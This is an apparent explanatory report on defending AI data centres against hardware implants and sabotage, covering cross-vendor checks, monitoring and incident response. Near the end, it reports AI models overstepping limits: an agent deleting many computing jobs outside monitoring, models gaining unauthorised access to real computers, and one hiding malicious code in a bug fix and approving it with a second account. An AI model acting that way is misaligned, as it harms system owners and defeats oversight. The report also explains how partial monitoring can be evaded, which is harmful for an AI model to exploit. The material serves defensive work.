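A cap on outgoing data does not stop code that already has its instructions. Stuxnet's pressure attack took over the system that protected the centrifuges, and Langner adds that the plant's own program then ran only when the malware allowed it. A safety device gives little protection if the attacker's code controls what it measures.

In an AI system, the damage may look like an ordinary fault. Smith and Ingram expect attackers to slow a system down, flood it with false alarms or make its answers less accurate. Staff may spend weeks looking for a software bug unless they can check the system's results against a second source.

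### Comparing results from different makers' hardware

One way to get a second source is to run the same work on hardware from three makers and accept any answer that at least two agree on. Suppose each unit has a probability *p* of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two are compromised is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the chance that all three are is *p*³. The chance that the majority is compromised is therefore

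3*p*² − 2*p*³

At *p* = 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 per cent, or one in 3,400. The attacker would also have to make the compromised units give the same wrong answer, since three different answers would alert the staff. With only two units, the staff could detect a disagreement but not tell which unit was right.

A shared chip or library removes most of the benefit, as it does with two encryption devices in a row. In the next table, each unit still has a total risk of 1 per cent, but part of that risk comes from the shared component.

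| Part of each unit's risk that comes from a shared component | Chance that at least two of three are compromised |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| One-tenth | 0.12% |
| Half | 0.51% |
| All | 1% |

Competing accelerator companies often share suppliers. TSMC makes the main chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, and nearly all the fast memory beside them comes from three companies. The formula also assumes that compromises happen by chance, but an attacker who knows about the comparison will target two makers.

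Mixing technologies also adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised settings, according to the NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues build on. Their draft requires different makers only for the encryption devices between buildings.

### The cost of checking a training run

Duplicating a large training run across three makers' hardware would rarely be worth it. Suppose, for illustration, that a run costs $100 million and takes 90 days on one maker's accelerators. Running it in full on all three makers' hardware would cost about $300 million, plus the work of adapting the software twice. If each step waited for the slowest machines, and those took 50 per cent longer, the run would take 135 days. The cost of full duplication always grows with the size of the run.

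Three models trained on different chips wouldn't match, because the chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, and these small differences grow as training goes on. A useful comparison starts each machine from the same saved state, runs one training step and allows a small tolerance for differences in the results. An attacker can hide errors within that tolerance, so it should be as tight as normal rounding permits.

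A cheaper method is to replay a random sample of steps on another maker's hardware. Replaying 1 per cent of the steps in this example would cost about $1 million, if the other hardware costs about the same to run. If the sabotage affected 300 steps, staff would have a 95 per cent chance of replaying at least one of them, but if it affected only one step, the chance would be 1 per cent. The attacker must not be able to predict which steps staff will replay. Staff also need to keep earlier saved states so that they have a clean one to return to if they find damage.

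Checking a trained model's answers takes less computing time than producing them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note that a model can process existing text three to ten times as fast as it can write new text. Their check would reveal faulty calculations as well as hidden data.

Full duplication makes more sense for inexpensive equipment. A second temperature sensor from another maker, wired to its own display, costs almost nothing compared with a hall of accelerators.

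### Segmentation, least privilege and separate monitoring

Network segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only specified connections between them. Cooling controllers, for example, do not need to reach the machines that hold the weights, and one server's management controller does not need to contact another's. Least privilege means giving each device, program and person only the access their work requires. Anthropic's listed protections include a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even if the password is valid.

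Monitoring should run on hardware that a compromised server can't alter. A network tap copies passing traffic and can send the copy over a one-way link to a separate computer. That computer should come from a different supplier than the switches it monitors.

| Measure | What it limits or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Spread to other parts of the site, and attempts to cross a boundary | Harm within one segment or over a permitted connection |
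| Least privilege | Use of access that a device doesn't need | Misuse of access that it does need |
| Network tap | Unexpected connections, amounts of data and times of activity | The content of encrypted traffic, and sabotage inside a chip |
| Separate power and temperature sensors | Physical changes that false readings would hide | Altered results that need no extra power |
| Activity records stored elsewhere | Which program started which, and when | Anything that malicious firmware keeps out of the records |

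Monitoring only some of a system's traffic gives less protection than it might seem to. Anthropic's report, as rud.is points out, shows that automated monitors examined 0.2 per cent of one category of the company's internal AI traffic. At that rate, an attacker could make about 1,500 malicious requests before the monitor had a 95 per cent chance of examining at least one.

Monitoring can also fail silently. From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting at Anthropic switched off a filter against biological misuse for traffic from outside contractors. It also switched off the record of what the filter would have flagged. This was a mistake, but an attacker could use an implant to do the same deliberately. A site should regularly send a harmless test signal that ought to raise an alarm, and investigate if it doesn't.

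### How people noticed past compromises

In many of the best-known cases, discovery began with something small that somebody decided to follow up.

| Case | What looked wrong | Who followed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Computers in Iran kept restarting | An analyst at a small Belarusian antivirus company |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | An employee seemed to have registered a second phone for logging in | Security staff at FireEye |
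| XZ Utils, 2024 | Logins took half a second longer | An engineer testing something else |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A computer ran out of memory | The computer's user |
| AOMEI, 2026 | A backup program started unusual programs | Researchers using two customers' monitoring records |

None of these people found the problem by inspecting a delivery. In the XZ and LiteLLM cases, the clue was a side effect that a more careful attacker might have avoided. The list is biased because it can't include implants that caused no visible trouble. It can help defenders decide which clues to follow, but not estimate how many compromises those clues would reveal.

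Staff can recognise a half-second delay only if they know the normal time. They should therefore record ordinary login times, memory use, power use and training speed when equipment is new, and repeat the measurements after each change. They should keep activity records for well over a year, since the SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for almost nine months. These records can help staff determine when an attack began, which is well worth the cost of storage.

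Without records, even a known incident can remain unexplained. rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which an AI agent outside the monitoring system deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were missing. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

Staff also need time to investigate small anomalies. If they have to close hundreds of alerts a day, they will probably dismiss a slow login. Anthropic's monitoring narrows its alerts to about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. A smaller site might aim for a few cases a day and give one person the authority to take a machine out of service while investigating. It should also give outsiders a way to report problems, because the supplier's first explanation may be wrong, as it was at AOMEI.

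### What to do about a suspected implant

Staff should first disconnect the machine from both the main and management networks. They should normally leave the power on, because the contents of memory are lost without it. If the machine is destroying data, they should cut the power even though this loses evidence. If the machine is a cooling or power controller, an operator has to take over by hand before anyone disconnects it. Staff should then use the inventory to find other machines with parts from the same delivery and move those away from sensitive work as well.

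Next, they copy the memory, the disks and the firmware, reading the firmware chip with a separate device. They record the hash of every copy and who has handled it. They must do this before anyone reflashes the machine (rewrites its firmware), because reflashing destroys the best evidence of what the implant did.

Whether reflashing is enough depends on what the investigation finds.

| Finding | Response |
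|---|---|
| Somebody altered the firmware, and the site has a file it trusts | Write the chip directly, read it back and compare |
| The implant is in the manufacturer's own signed firmware | Replace the device with another maker's |
| The keys or root of trust may be compromised | Replace the board |
| The board has an unlisted chip, or staff suspect a hardware Trojan | Replace it and inspect others from the batch |
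| The investigation can't tell | Replace anything that handles weights or controls other machines |

Staff shouldn't reflash through the machine's own update function, which the iLOBleed implant could fake. They also have to reflash or replace network cards and other parts that have their own firmware, or one of them may reinfect the server. Attestation can then confirm that the machine loaded the approved firmware. A repaired machine should do unimportant work under close monitoring for some time before it goes back to its original use.

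Any model the machine trained or stored is suspect from the earliest possible date of infection. If nobody knows that date, the safe choice is the day the part arrived. Staff can compare stored weights with copies kept elsewhere. For a model trained on the machine, they can replay saved steps on clean hardware. If the results differ, they can return to the last state saved before the infection. If too few saved states remain, they have to retrain the model or restrict its use, because testing its answers can't rule out a hidden trigger. The same applies to every model later adapted from it.

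The site should then warn the supplier, other customers it knows of and the authorities, through a channel that doesn't rely on the suspect equipment. If the supplier itself may be responsible, the site should tell the authorities first. IAPS wants AI companies and governments to share near misses as well as breaches. It cites a significant 2023 breach that OpenAI chose not to report because the company judged that the attacker acted alone, with no link to a foreign government. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) defines a "critical safety incident" to include malicious changes to a model's weights as well as their theft. A rule limited to theft would leave out sabotage, which the supplier's other customers may need to hear about even more urgently.

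### Exercises

The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues adopt for outgoing data requires regular tests of whether data can get out. In such a test, a trusted person tries to send out a harmless file as large as the model, once over each route, including the management network. The test shows how much data left before anyone noticed, how long staff took to stop it, and which routes nobody was watching.

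A sabotage exercise needs a harmless fault that the organiser already knows about. The organiser could introduce small arithmetic errors on one machine during a test run, or give one temperature sensor a false reading, and see whether the comparison detects the fault. To test the response, the organiser could change a reference value so that a healthy server fails attestation, then ask the staff to decide whether to reflash or replace the server. Only a few people should know beforehand, and one of them must be able to stop the exercise.

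Few results have been published, and no AI data centre appears to have described an exercise with a planted hardware implant. The nearest public example concerns software. In February and March 2026, a member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to rud.is, the attacks revealed several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

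Exercises that use AI models as attackers need their own limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which its models reached the internet from a test environment that another company had set up wrongly, and gained unauthorised access to real computers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In ten runs a model acted against real targets, and in one of them it attempted a supply-chain attack by hiding malicious code in a genuine bug fix and using a second account to approve it. Before such an exercise, staff should themselves try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment.
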